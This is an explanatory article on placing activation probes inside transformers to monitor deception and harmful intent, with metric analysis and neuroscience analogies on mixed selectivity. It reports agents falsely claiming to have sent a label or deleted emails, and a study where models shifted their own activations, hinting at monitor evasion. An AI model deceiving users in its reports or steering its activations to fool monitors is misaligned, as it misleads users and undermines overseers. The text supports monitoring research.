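# Where in a network to place monitors for deception and harmful intent

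## Where a monitor can read inside a transformer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which never appear in the text. An activation monitor reads some of these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they resemble activations recorded during deception or during help with something dangerous. The monitor usually uses a probe, a small classifier trained on activations without changing the model. In *Undercurrent*, a description of software for running probes on live traffic, Khatri (2026) notes that a probe can flag a reply before the model writes the problematic words, which a filter on finished text cannot do.

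Anyone building a probe has to choose a reading site, meaning a kind of activation and a depth in the network. Most choose the residual stream, which Khatri calls the standard probing site. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, also has three other kinds of activation, one of which is several times wider than the residual stream.

### One layer, step by step

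A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is a simple feed-forward network. Each block takes the vector as input, computes a result, and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

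Write $x_l$ for one token's stream vector on entry to layer $l$, $a_l$ for what the attention block adds (the attention output) and $m_l$ for what the MLP block adds (the MLP output). Then

$$x'_l = x_l + a_l, \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + m_l = x_l + a_l + m_l.$$

The MLP block takes the middle vector $x'_l$ as input, so it already has the attention output of the same layer. A normalization step rescales the vector before it enters each block but leaves the stream itself unscaled. Some models, such as those in *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026), run the two blocks in parallel, so both start from $x_l$.

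Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. It has several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of short vectors derived from their streams, and multiplies the average by a matrix that brings it to the width of the stream. The attention output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

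The MLP block handles each token separately. In current models it multiplies the normalized stream vector $x$ by two matrices, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, which gives two much longer vectors. It passes one of them through the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost as they were and brings large negative numbers close to zero. It then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and a third matrix brings the product back to the width of the stream:

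$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x), \qquad m = W_{down}\,h.$$

The long vector $h$ is the MLP hidden layer, and each entry is a neuron. Shazeer (2020) proposed this gated design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and the model description in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026) still gives the same formula.

A single neuron therefore takes two weighted sums of the stream, squashes one of them (the gate sum), and multiplies the two. If the gate sum is 2 and the other sum is 3, the neuron's value is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. If the gate sum falls to −4 while the other stays at 3, the value is about −0.2, and the neuron is nearly off. The block multiplies this value by the neuron's column of $W_{down}$ and adds the result to the stream. The multiplication lets a neuron respond to a combination of properties,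 which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity when they find it in the brain.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of a widely studied family of open models. The version with 8 billion parameters, which includes Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. Each of its layers offers these vectors for every token:

| Reading site | Symbol | Width in Llama-3.1-8B |
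|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $x$ | 4,096 |
| Attention output | $a$ | 4,096 |
| MLP hidden layer | $h$ | 14,336 |
| MLP output | $m$ | 4,096 |

The hidden layer is 3.5 times as wide as the stream, and costs 3.5 times as much to record. The 70-billion-parameter version has the same ratio (28,672 to 8,192), and the largest, at 405 billion, a slightly lower one of 3.25. Older models typically used a ratio of four. The gated design explains part of the change. An ungated block has two matrices, so with a stream of width $d$ and a hidden layer of width $4d$ it needs $8d^2$ weights. A gated block has three, and the same budget buys a width of only $8d/3$, the target that *Rethinking Weight Tying* adopts. Llama's designers chose a wider layer than that parity requires. (Mixture-of-experts models, which divide the hidden layer among many small networks and run only a few per token, need separate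 treatment.)

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons across its layers, and they all communicate through a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Halfway up the model, the stream has 56 times as many neurons below it as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call such vectors "bottleneck activations" and expected them to be unusually hard to interpret. They also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, since rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would give exactly the same model. There is therefore no architectural reason for a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything by itself. The hidden layer does have a privileged basis, because SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately. This difference matters a great deal for monitoring a handful of individual units, but a rotation makes no difference to a linear probe with an ordinary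 penalty on the size of its weights.

### What "MLP activations" can mean

As the table shows, the MLP block contains a wide vector and a narrow one. Researchers call both "MLP activations", which makes papers on this subject easy to misread.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, report that probes on attention or MLP activations beat probes on the residual stream. This is not evidence that probing the wider hidden layer helps, because every site they compare is as narrow as the residual stream. Their method section refers to attention and MLP *outputs*, and the size of their probe confirms this. They join the activations of all layers into one long vector and give the parameter count of their single linear layer on Llama-3.1-8B as 262,000. Thirty-two layers of 4,096 numbers make 131,072, and a linear layer with two outputs,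 one per class, has twice that many weights. On the hidden layers, even one output would have needed 458,752 weights.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with the wide vector. The blog post *Literature Review* summarizes this approach as using "MLP activations rather than outputs", which reverses the usage in He and colleagues.

The term "neuron" is also ambiguous. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B with 33 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, and the extra "layer" is presumably the token vector before the first layer processes it. Layer numbers can therefore differ by one between papers on the same model.

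The same confusion can occur in code. Khatri describes how vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, postpones one addition in Llama-type models to save time. Each layer passes on two vectors whose sum is the true stream, but software would naturally take just one of them, the MLP output, as the layer's result. Since both vectors have 4,096 entries, this mistake doesn't cause a crash. Khatri's own library corrects for it. The library lets a user read the stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the stream after the final normalization. It has no setting for the hidden layer, which suggests that people rarely ask for it.

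### How a probe is trained and scored

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results, and adds a constant: $s = w \cdot x + b$. A high score triggers an alarm. To train the probe, researchers run labeled examples through the model, record the activations at the chosen site, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until harmful or deceptive examples score high and the others score low. The usual method, logistic regression, converts $s$ to a probability between 0 and 1 and penalizes confident mistakes most.

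*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) uses about the simplest setup. It records the residual stream as it enters each of a model's 32 layers, at two token positions, and fits a separate logistic regression to each of the 64 layer-position combinations, without rescaling the activations.

A label normally applies to a whole text of many tokens, so a builder must also decide how to combine them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on activations averaged over all tokens. When they also averaged at test time, the probe did badly on long prompts, where a dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of the text. With the same site and trained weights, it did better when they scored every token, smoothed the scores by averaging each one with the previous smoothed value, and took the maximum.

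How a probe is trained can make more difference than the site it reads from. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a median AUROC across a range of tasks of 0.814 for a linear probe trained with their own software and 0.944 for a logistic regression baseline from earlier work. Both are linear classifiers, though they may have differed in more than the training procedure. A gap of that size could easily hide a difference between sites or create an apparent one, so a comparison of sites is informative only when everything else stays fixed.

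AUROC, the most common metric, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92.

For a monitor this number can mislead badly. Imagine 10 harmful requests among 1,000 harmless ones, and two probes:

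- Probe A scores nine of the harmful requests above every harmless one, and the tenth in the middle of the harmless pile. It wins 9,500 of 10,000 pairs.
- Probe B scores all ten harmful requests above 950 harmless ones but below the other 50. It also wins 9,500 of 10,000 pairs.

Both probes have an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, ten in all, and sets each probe's alarm threshold accordingly, probe A catches nine of the ten harmful requests. Probe B catches none, because ten harmless requests score higher than every harmful one. The operator experiences this detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, not the AUROC.

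Its weakness is that it depends on one threshold and is noisy when there are few examples. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC, which averages the detection rate over logarithmically spaced false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas in ordinary AUROC everything below 1% makes up a hundredth of the total. Probe A has a log-space AUROC of 0.90. Probe B, which detects nothing below a false-positive rate of 5% and everything above it, scores 0.15. Random guessing scores about 0.02 in log-space AUROC and 0.5 in ordinary AUROC, so the two kinds of scores are not directly comparable.

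Real probes behave like Probe B. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained one to detect false claims in the reports that AI agents give users after carrying out a task. Its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the false-positive rate applies to single turns and the detection rate to whole runs. Over 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark, a 1% false-positive rate per turn gives about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

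The acceptable false positive rate depends on traffic. The misuse defense in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which combines probes with separate classifiers, refuses 0.05% of production traffic. That is below the range of false positive rates over which log-space AUROC is normally computed.

### Why the hidden layer holds no new information

It is tempting to think that a vector of 14,336 numbers must contain more than one of 4,096. At a given token it cannot. The MLP block computes $h$ from the mid-layer stream $x'$ at that same token by fixed arithmetic, with no other input. Suppose somebody had a perfect deception detector that took $h$ as input. Putting the gate and up matrices in front of it would turn it into an equally perfect detector that takes $x'$. In the language of information theory, for any concept $c$,

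$$I(c;h) \le I(c;x'),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The hidden layer may even hold slightly less, since the normalization step discards the length of the stream vector.

The argument also applies to the MLP output, but not to the attention output $a$. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so $a$ can contain something that wasn't in this token's stream when it entered the layer. That information is then added into the sum $x'$, where it may be harder to detect. The argument is also limited to the mid-layer stream, while many tools save the stream only between layers.

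Sites can differ in how easily a simple probe can extract the information. Suppose a direction in the stream runs from hostile (−2) through neutral (0) to flattering (+2), and the concept to detect is "not neutral". No linear probe on this one number works, because a single cut-off cannot put −2 and +2 on the same side and 0 on the other. If a gated neuron uses the number for both of its sums, its value is 3.5 for +2, 0.5 for −2 and 0 for neutral, so a cut-off at 0.2 separates neutral from the other two. The neuron adds no new information, but it applies a nonlinear function that the linear probe cannot.

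The MLP output loses some of this advantage. Because $m = W_{down}h$, any linear probe on the MLP output is equivalent to some linear probe on the hidden layer, but not every linear probe on the hidden layer has an equivalent on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W_{down}$ maps 14,336 dimensions to 4,096, so at least 10,240 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. If a concept is linearly readable only along those directions, a probe on the MLP output will miss it.

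Whether the choice of site matters in practice depends on how the residual stream represents the concept. For truthfulness, other sites seem to offer little gain over the stream. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on the same activations, across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the difference in AUROC never exceeds 0.01. A nonlinear classifier also doesn't need a site where the model has already done the nonlinear processing. *HalluTracer* (2026) finds that probes on selected attention heads and probes on the full residual stream differ by at most 0.005 on two of its three datasets, with the stream ahead on the third.

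Whether a monitor can detect harmful intent at a given layer can depend on how it reads the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tests several readouts at every layer of 12 models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the scores that project the residual stream onto a single direction drop below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Another readout, trained on the same activations, stays above 0.95 throughout, so those layers contain information about harmful intent that the linear projections miss.

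A wider site also needs more training data. The fitting set in *Unread or Unenforced?* has 200 examples. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate 200 points in general position under any labeling, even a random one. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything that generalizes, and moving to 14,336 dimensions adds more ways to fit the labels by chance. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) shows the effect on a small scale, in a test of whether an agent has encountered planted instructions. When its linear probe read three neighboring layers joined together instead of one, tripling the input, mean AUROC on held-out data fell from 0.964 to 0.956 and the results varied more. The drop is small, and both probes used the same training settings, which may have suited the smaller one better.

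A probe may also fail to carry over to data unlike its training set. When many directions separate the training examples equally well, the training procedure picks one of them, and only testing under new conditions shows whether that direction tracks the concept or an accidental feature of the examples. *Unread or Unenforced?* tests this by fitting its probe on plain text and applying it, without refitting, to encoded text. Two sites with the same information and the same accuracy on data like the training set can perform differently on such a test, and we can't predict from width which will do better.

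### Deception and harmful intent are different targets

Deception is something the model does. Zhang and colleagues define it as a report by the model that materially misleads the user, and they sort cases into false claims, omissions and evasive wording. Harmful intent often belongs to the user, and He and colleagues label whole exchanges between a user and an assistant by whether they contain harmful content, such as requests for help in making chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues monitor only the prompt, before the model starts to respond.

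Deception and harmful intent can occur separately. A model that gives a would-be poisoner an accurate synthesis route deceives nobody. In one run in *AgentDecept*, an agent deceived a user although neither wanted to do harm. The user had asked it to email a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, sent it under the original file name, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

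Detecting harmful intent and detecting deception also require different evidence. Dangerous subject matter often shows in the words themselves, and in three of the four model families in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, linear readouts exceed an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onward. It is harder to tell an attacker from a biologist who uses the same vocabulary, and this is where the monitors studied by He and colleagues raise false alarms. Deception may not show in the words at all. In another run, an agent reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails, when it had used up its quota and deleted none. The same report would have been honest if the emails had been deleted, so only a comparison with earlier tool results exposes the deception. Attention has to bring those results to the tokens of the report before any site there can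 reflect the mismatch. Deception may therefore need a later layer, or a site closer to the attention output, than a dangerous topic does, though this is a guess from what the task requires. A site's good record on weapons requests is thus weak evidence that it will detect lies.

When a monitor looks for deception, the model it monitors may be the one deceiving, and may have some control over the activations the monitor reads. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, showed models a series of sentences, each labeled according to the model's own residual-stream activations along some direction. After enough examples, the models could predict the label of a new sentence better than chance. When told to imitate one of the labels, they wrote sentences that shifted their activations toward that label,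 most strongly along a direction that separated moral from immoral behavior. The task explicitly asked for this shift, so the experiment did not show a model evading a monitor. A user with harmful intent cannot control the activations directly and can only try different prompts.

Many deception datasets blur this distinction. The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini models behaving deceptively. The probe detected one model's response to another model's lie, which is closer to monitoring a user's request for misuse than to detecting a model's own lie.

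## Mixed selectivity in the monkey prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals hold things in memory and switch between rules. Many of its neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once, and physiologists long neglected them because no simple label fitted. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that these neurons make it easier to decode information about the task from the whole population's firing rates with a linear classifier, the equivalent of a linear probe on a language model's activations.

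### The task and the recordings

The data came from an experiment by Melissa Warden and Earl Miller, in which two monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. The first object was one of a set of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. In some blocks of trials, the monkey then took a recognition test, in which it saw a second sequence and released a bar if that sequence matched the first. In other blocks it took a recall test, in which three objects appeared together and it had to look at the two it had seen, in the right order. Four first objects, three second objects and two tests make 24 conditions.

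Rigotti and colleagues analyzed 237 neurons from one area on the side of the prefrontal cortex. One fired when object C came first, and more strongly in blocks with the recognition test. Another fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in recall blocks and only if C had come first. No sum of separate responses to the first object, the second object and the test reproduces the second neuron's pattern, so its selectivity is nonlinear. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity might add four spikes per second for object C and two for the recognition test, regardless of the other conditions.

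### Decoding without classical selectivity

Physiologists usually call a neuron selective for the type of test if its average firing rate differs between recognition and recall trials. But a neuron could fire ten times per second for object A in recognition blocks and for object B in recall blocks, and be silent for the other two combinations. Its average would be five times per second in both tests, even though changing the test changes its rate for each object.

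To find out how much information of this kind the population held, Rigotti and colleagues added noise to each neuron's responses until its averages for the two tests were equal, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They did the same for each of the two objects. Decoding accuracy for all three aspects peaked close to 100% with the original data, and the decoder could still recover all three from the altered data. Its accuracy for the type of test in the altered data started at chance and rose toward the original level as the monkey saw more objects. It also rose when the researchers enlarged the population to 1,000 by adding artificial neurons, each a copy of a recorded one with the objects relabeled.

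Some of that climb follows from arithmetic. If every neuron has the same average for both tests, so does any weighted sum of neurons, and a linear readout cannot put all the recognition conditions above its threshold and all the recall conditions below. It can classify all but one correctly if the last falls far enough on the wrong side to balance the averages. Before any object appears there are only two conditions, so the readout can get only one of two right, which is chance. The ceiling rises to seven out of eight after one object and 23 out of 24 after two. A population with purely linear mixing would stay at chance throughout, because removing its average response to the test removes all its information about the test.

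The researchers did not record all 237 neurons at the same time. They combined separate recordings into population patterns, which discards any noise the neurons share. They report that ignoring these noise correlations made no appreciable difference to decoding, but shared noise considerably affects how much additional neurons can contribute.

### Counting the labelings a linear readout can produce

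The dimensionality of a set of activity patterns is the smallest number of axes needed to specify them all. Patterns along a straight line have dimensionality one, however many neurons the researchers record. Noise makes a direct count unreliable, since it scatters each pattern a little in every direction, so Rigotti and colleagues counted something else. Give each of the 24 conditions a label of 0 or 1. There are $2^{24}$ ways to do this, or about 16.8 million. The researchers estimated, by testing on held-out trials, for how many of these labelings a linear classifier could produce the right output. Calling that number $N_c$, they took the dimensionality to be

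$$d = \log_2 N_c .$$

During the delay after the second object, $d$ reached its maximum of 24 as the population grew, first with recorded neurons and then with artificial ones. At that point, a weighted sum and a threshold could answer every yes-or-no question about the 24 conditions. In a simulated population of equally noisy neurons that each responded to just one aspect of the task, $d$ stayed below 8. Each dimension doubles the number of labelings, so the first population allowed more than 65,000 times as many as the second.

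The simulated neurons fell short because each one's response is a sum of separate effects of the first object, the second object and the test. The four possible first objects give three independent directions, the four possible second objects give three more, and the two tests give one, for a total of seven. Adding more neurons of this kind would not increase that total. Similarly, if the 14,336 neurons in a language model's MLP hidden layer responded almost linearly to the residual stream, a linear probe could get practically nothing from them that it couldn't get from the stream's 4,096 numbers.

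*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes this embedding dimensionality from intrinsic dimensionality, which it connects to the underlying variables a population encodes. In the paper's terms, an MLP block can raise the embedding dimensionality of the stream vector it receives but not the intrinsic dimensionality.

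### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

If high dimensionality helps the animal act correctly, it should fall when the animal gets a trial wrong. Rigotti and colleagues checked this in the recall test, since the monkeys made too few mistakes in recognition. They used the 121 neurons with enough error trials. With 12 conditions, the maximum dimensionality was 12. It was close to that on correct trials and dropped significantly on error trials.

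A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the recordings gave no evidence that the monkeys had forgotten them. To see which part of the response had changed, the researchers split each neuron's activity into a linear part, which a sum of separate responses could explain, and a nonlinear remainder. The difference between correct and error trials remained when they subtracted the linear part but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

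This is a correlation in one task, and it doesn't establish that losing the nonlinear part caused the mistakes. The researchers suggest that influences unrelated to the task disturbed the mixing, and they give a theoretical argument that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such influences. They write that nonlinear mixing is "most useful but also most fragile." In a language model, a probe for a combination of properties could fail under unusual conditions while probes for the separate properties keep working.

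### A lie as an exclusive-or

Deception can be such a combination. Let $a$ be 1 if a model believes a statement and 0 if it believes the opposite, and let $b$ be 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The model lies when $a$ and $b$ differ, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR).

No linear readout of $a$ and $b$ alone can find the lies. For any score $s = w_1a + w_2b + c$, the two lies add up to the same total as the two honest cases:

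$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2c = s(1,1) + s(0,0).$$

If both lies scored above the alarm threshold and both honest cases below it, the left side would have to be larger. With the four cases equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. Now add one unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The score $a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is linear in the three numbers and right in every case:

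| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it, asserts it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Believes it, denies it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Disbelieves it, asserts it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Disbelieves it, denies it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

The extra unit is active only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. A gated neuron like those in Llama can do the same by multiplication. If $a$ is its gate sum and $b$ is its other sum, its value is 0.73 when both are 1 and zero otherwise, so the probe needs a weight of −2.74 on it instead of −2.

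Mice appear to use a similar solution. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment in which a mouse had to compare a remembered cue with a visible one to decide which way to turn for a reward. The correct direction was the exclusive-or of the two cues. Some neurons responded to only one combination of remembered and visible cues, and a relatively small number of these neurons together represented the reward direction accurately.

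A deception monitor may not have to read the hidden layer. An earlier MLP block may already have computed the mismatch and written it to the residual stream, and some language models represent exclusive-or combinations linearly there. The training data can hide the problem. If every lie in a dataset is a false statement that the model asserts, the simple score $b - a$ separates lies from honesty perfectly. But when the model lies by denying a true statement, the score is −1, the lowest of all four cases.

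### Mixing is different from superposition

Interpretability researchers use two terms that sound like mixed selectivity. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as legal language and recipes. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. This works tolerably well if few features are active at a time.

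Small examples show how polysemanticity, superposition and nonlinear mixing differ. Suppose one neuron's value is $a + b$ and another's is $a - b$. Both neurons mix two variables, and both are polysemantic if the variables are unrelated. The two features lie at right angles in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. The mixing is linear, so a linear probe still cannot read the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$. Adding the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ introduces nonlinear mixing, still without superposition. Superposition occurs if three features share two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. A probe pointing along one feature then also picks up minus half of each of the others.

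A wide hidden layer might help a monitor in two ways. It might separate features that superposition had packed into few dimensions, or it might compute nonlinear combinations of a few variables, spreading them over many dimensions. Better accuracy on the hidden layer wouldn't by itself show which had happened, and neither would finding that its neurons respond to several features or variables.

### How common mixing is across the cortex

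Rigotti and colleagues studied one prefrontal area in one experiment, and some later recordings have given different results. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compares part of the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain. It reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader survey, based on recordings of nearly 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the side of the image, the animal's choice, the movement of its whiskers and whether it got a reward. If neurons specialize, these eight-number profiles should form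 clusters. The researchers compared the clusters with those in random data that had the same averages and correlations. Among regions with at least 50 suitable neurons, only three had significantly tighter clusters than the random data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary touch area.

That result is about diversity more than nonlinearity, since neurons that added up the variables with random weights wouldn't form clusters either. A separate test of linear readouts bears more directly on monitoring. Posani and colleagues took 16 combinations of four variables and merged any that a linear decoder could not tell apart in a given region, which left between 5 and 16 conditions. They then repeatedly divided these conditions into two random groups. In almost every region, a linear decoder could read roughly 90% or more of the divisions. But a division counted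 as readable at only 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so the test is evidence of flexible representations but doesn't show readouts anywhere near reliable enough for an alarm.

*Nature* published a revised version in 2026. In the announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, co-author Stefano Fusi calls specialized neurons exceptions. He had earlier acknowledged in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, real-world situations than turning a wheel.

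Mixed selectivity is also easy to produce. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a reservoir, a network with fixed random connections, in which 99.9% of 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity. Finding mixed neurons in a language model is therefore poor evidence that training has produced the particular combination a monitor needs.

### Wide layers can fit random labels

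The dimensions that let a readout answer any question also let it learn nonsense. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labelings of $P$ points a linear classifier with a threshold can produce in $N$ dimensions. If the points are in general position, meaning that they don't line up in any special way, the number is

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For the four corners of a square, with $P=4$ and $N=2$, this gives 14 of the 16 possible labelings, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With up to $N+1$ points, every labeling is separable. At $2(N+1)$ points exactly half are, and when $N$ is large the share drops from nearly all to nearly none within a narrow range around that number. So $N$ dimensions are enough to separate about $2N$ randomly labeled points.

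In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can fit random labels on up to about 8,200 examples from the residual stream, or 28,700 from the hidden layer. If 10,000 training examples are labelled by coin toss, a probe on the stream has practically no chance of fitting them all, while a probe on one hidden layer can always do it, provided the points are in general position. Joining layers also raises the limit. He and colleagues fed their harmful-intent probe 131,072 numbers per example, so it could fit about 262,000 random labels.

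Cover's formula describes only what a probe can fit. Real labels are not random, and a penalty on large weights discourages solutions that depend on tiny differences between examples. Still, comparing the stream and the hidden layer using the same few thousand examples and the same penalty may put the hidden layer at a disadvantage, while reporting accuracy on the training examples would favor the hidden layer.

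### Telling cases apart and recognizing variants

A useful monitor has to separate similar cases that differ in meaning, like a poisoner's question and a toxicologist's, while treating different versions of the same case alike. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this conflict in neurons that mix two sources of information through random connections. The balance depended on sparseness, the fraction of inputs to which a neuron responds. A neuron with a high firing threshold responds to few combinations, which makes similar inputs easier to tell apart but lets a small disturbance change which neurons are active. A lower threshold makes the representation steadier but less specific. The best fraction depended on the task but was close to one in ten in the realistic cases they analyzed.

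The locust's smell system is an extreme case of widening, with about 800 neurons feeding some 50,000. That is an expansion of more than 60 times, compared with 3.5 times in Llama. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* uses measured properties of the circuit to calculate how this expansion affects a pair of smells. Input patterns that are already similar become relatively more similar in the larger population, and dissimilar ones move further apart. The firing threshold determines how similar two patterns must be to become more similar, and the cutoff is sharp. At the locust's threshold, about 1% of the larger population is active.

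*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes the same conflict between discrimination and generalization using two model populations. A population with random nonlinear mixing has high dimensionality and discriminates well but generalizes poorly, while a population tuned only to what the task requires does the reverse. This suggests that probes on the hidden layer could do better than probes on the stream when test examples resemble the training set, and worse when they don't. However, Posani and colleagues point out that a representation can be fully separable and still generalize like a low-dimensional one, a combination that Bernardi and colleagues had found in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

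### Noise that more neurons cannot remove

If neurons made independent errors, a readout could average them away by using more neurons. Shared errors are harder to deal with, but many kinds do no harm. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, showed that the harmful kind shifts the whole population's activity in the same direction as a real change in the stimulus would, so a readout cannot distinguish it from the signal.

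*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the resulting formula. Let $I_0$ be the information that $N$ neurons would carry without this kind of noise, measured by how finely a linear readout could distinguish two similar stimuli, and let $\epsilon$ be the strength of the noise. The information actually available is

$$I_N = \frac{I_0}{1+\epsilon I_0} < \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

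Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and each neuron would contribute one unit. Then 100 neurons give 50 units, 350 give 78, and the total stays below 100 however many neurons are added. The original proof covered only certain patterns of noise, but the later paper shows that the conclusion also holds when researchers record growing samples from one fixed population.

The cap arises naturally when a small population feeds a larger one. As *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains, the cortex gets its input from fewer neurons than it contains, so it inherits the noise in that input along with the signal. The MLP hidden layer is likewise larger than the residual stream that feeds it. Irrelevant differences between texts can act as noise in a language model, even though its neurons don't fire at random. If a novel with a lying narrator shifts the stream in the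 same direction as a real lie by the model, every neuron that reads this direction shifts too. A wider layer helps only if some neurons combine that direction with another that distinguishes fiction from fact.

Noise of this kind is usually too small to measure directly because larger, harmless correlations hide it. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* instead examined how information grew with the number of neurons, using simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Anyone comparing sites in a language model could run a similar check by training probes on larger and larger random subsets of the hidden layer. If accuracy on new data levels off well before the subsets include all 14,336 neurons, the extra width adds little.

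## Decoders that carry over to new conditions in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists usually test a decoder on new trials from the same conditions they used to train it, but a monitor will be used on kinds of text that its builders never collected. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used recordings from monkeys to study whether decoders work in conditions left out of training. They found that a population of neurons can support almost any linear readout and still represent a few variables in a way that lets a decoder trained on some conditions work on others.

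### A rule the monkeys had to infer

Two monkeys learned to release a button after seeing two of four abstract images and to keep holding it after the other two. For two images, a correct response earned a drink. For the others, it only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct action reversed for all four images and the reward changed for two of them. Each of the two sets of rules is called a context. In the trials analyzed, nothing on the screen indicated the context.

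The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. They then did better than chance on the other images the first time each appeared under the new rules. This suggests they knew the four rules changed together, though Bernardi and colleagues concede that memorizing a large table of trial sequences could produce the same behavior.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, action and reward. The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They also recorded 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe, and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, on that lobe's inner surface.

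### Measuring what carries over

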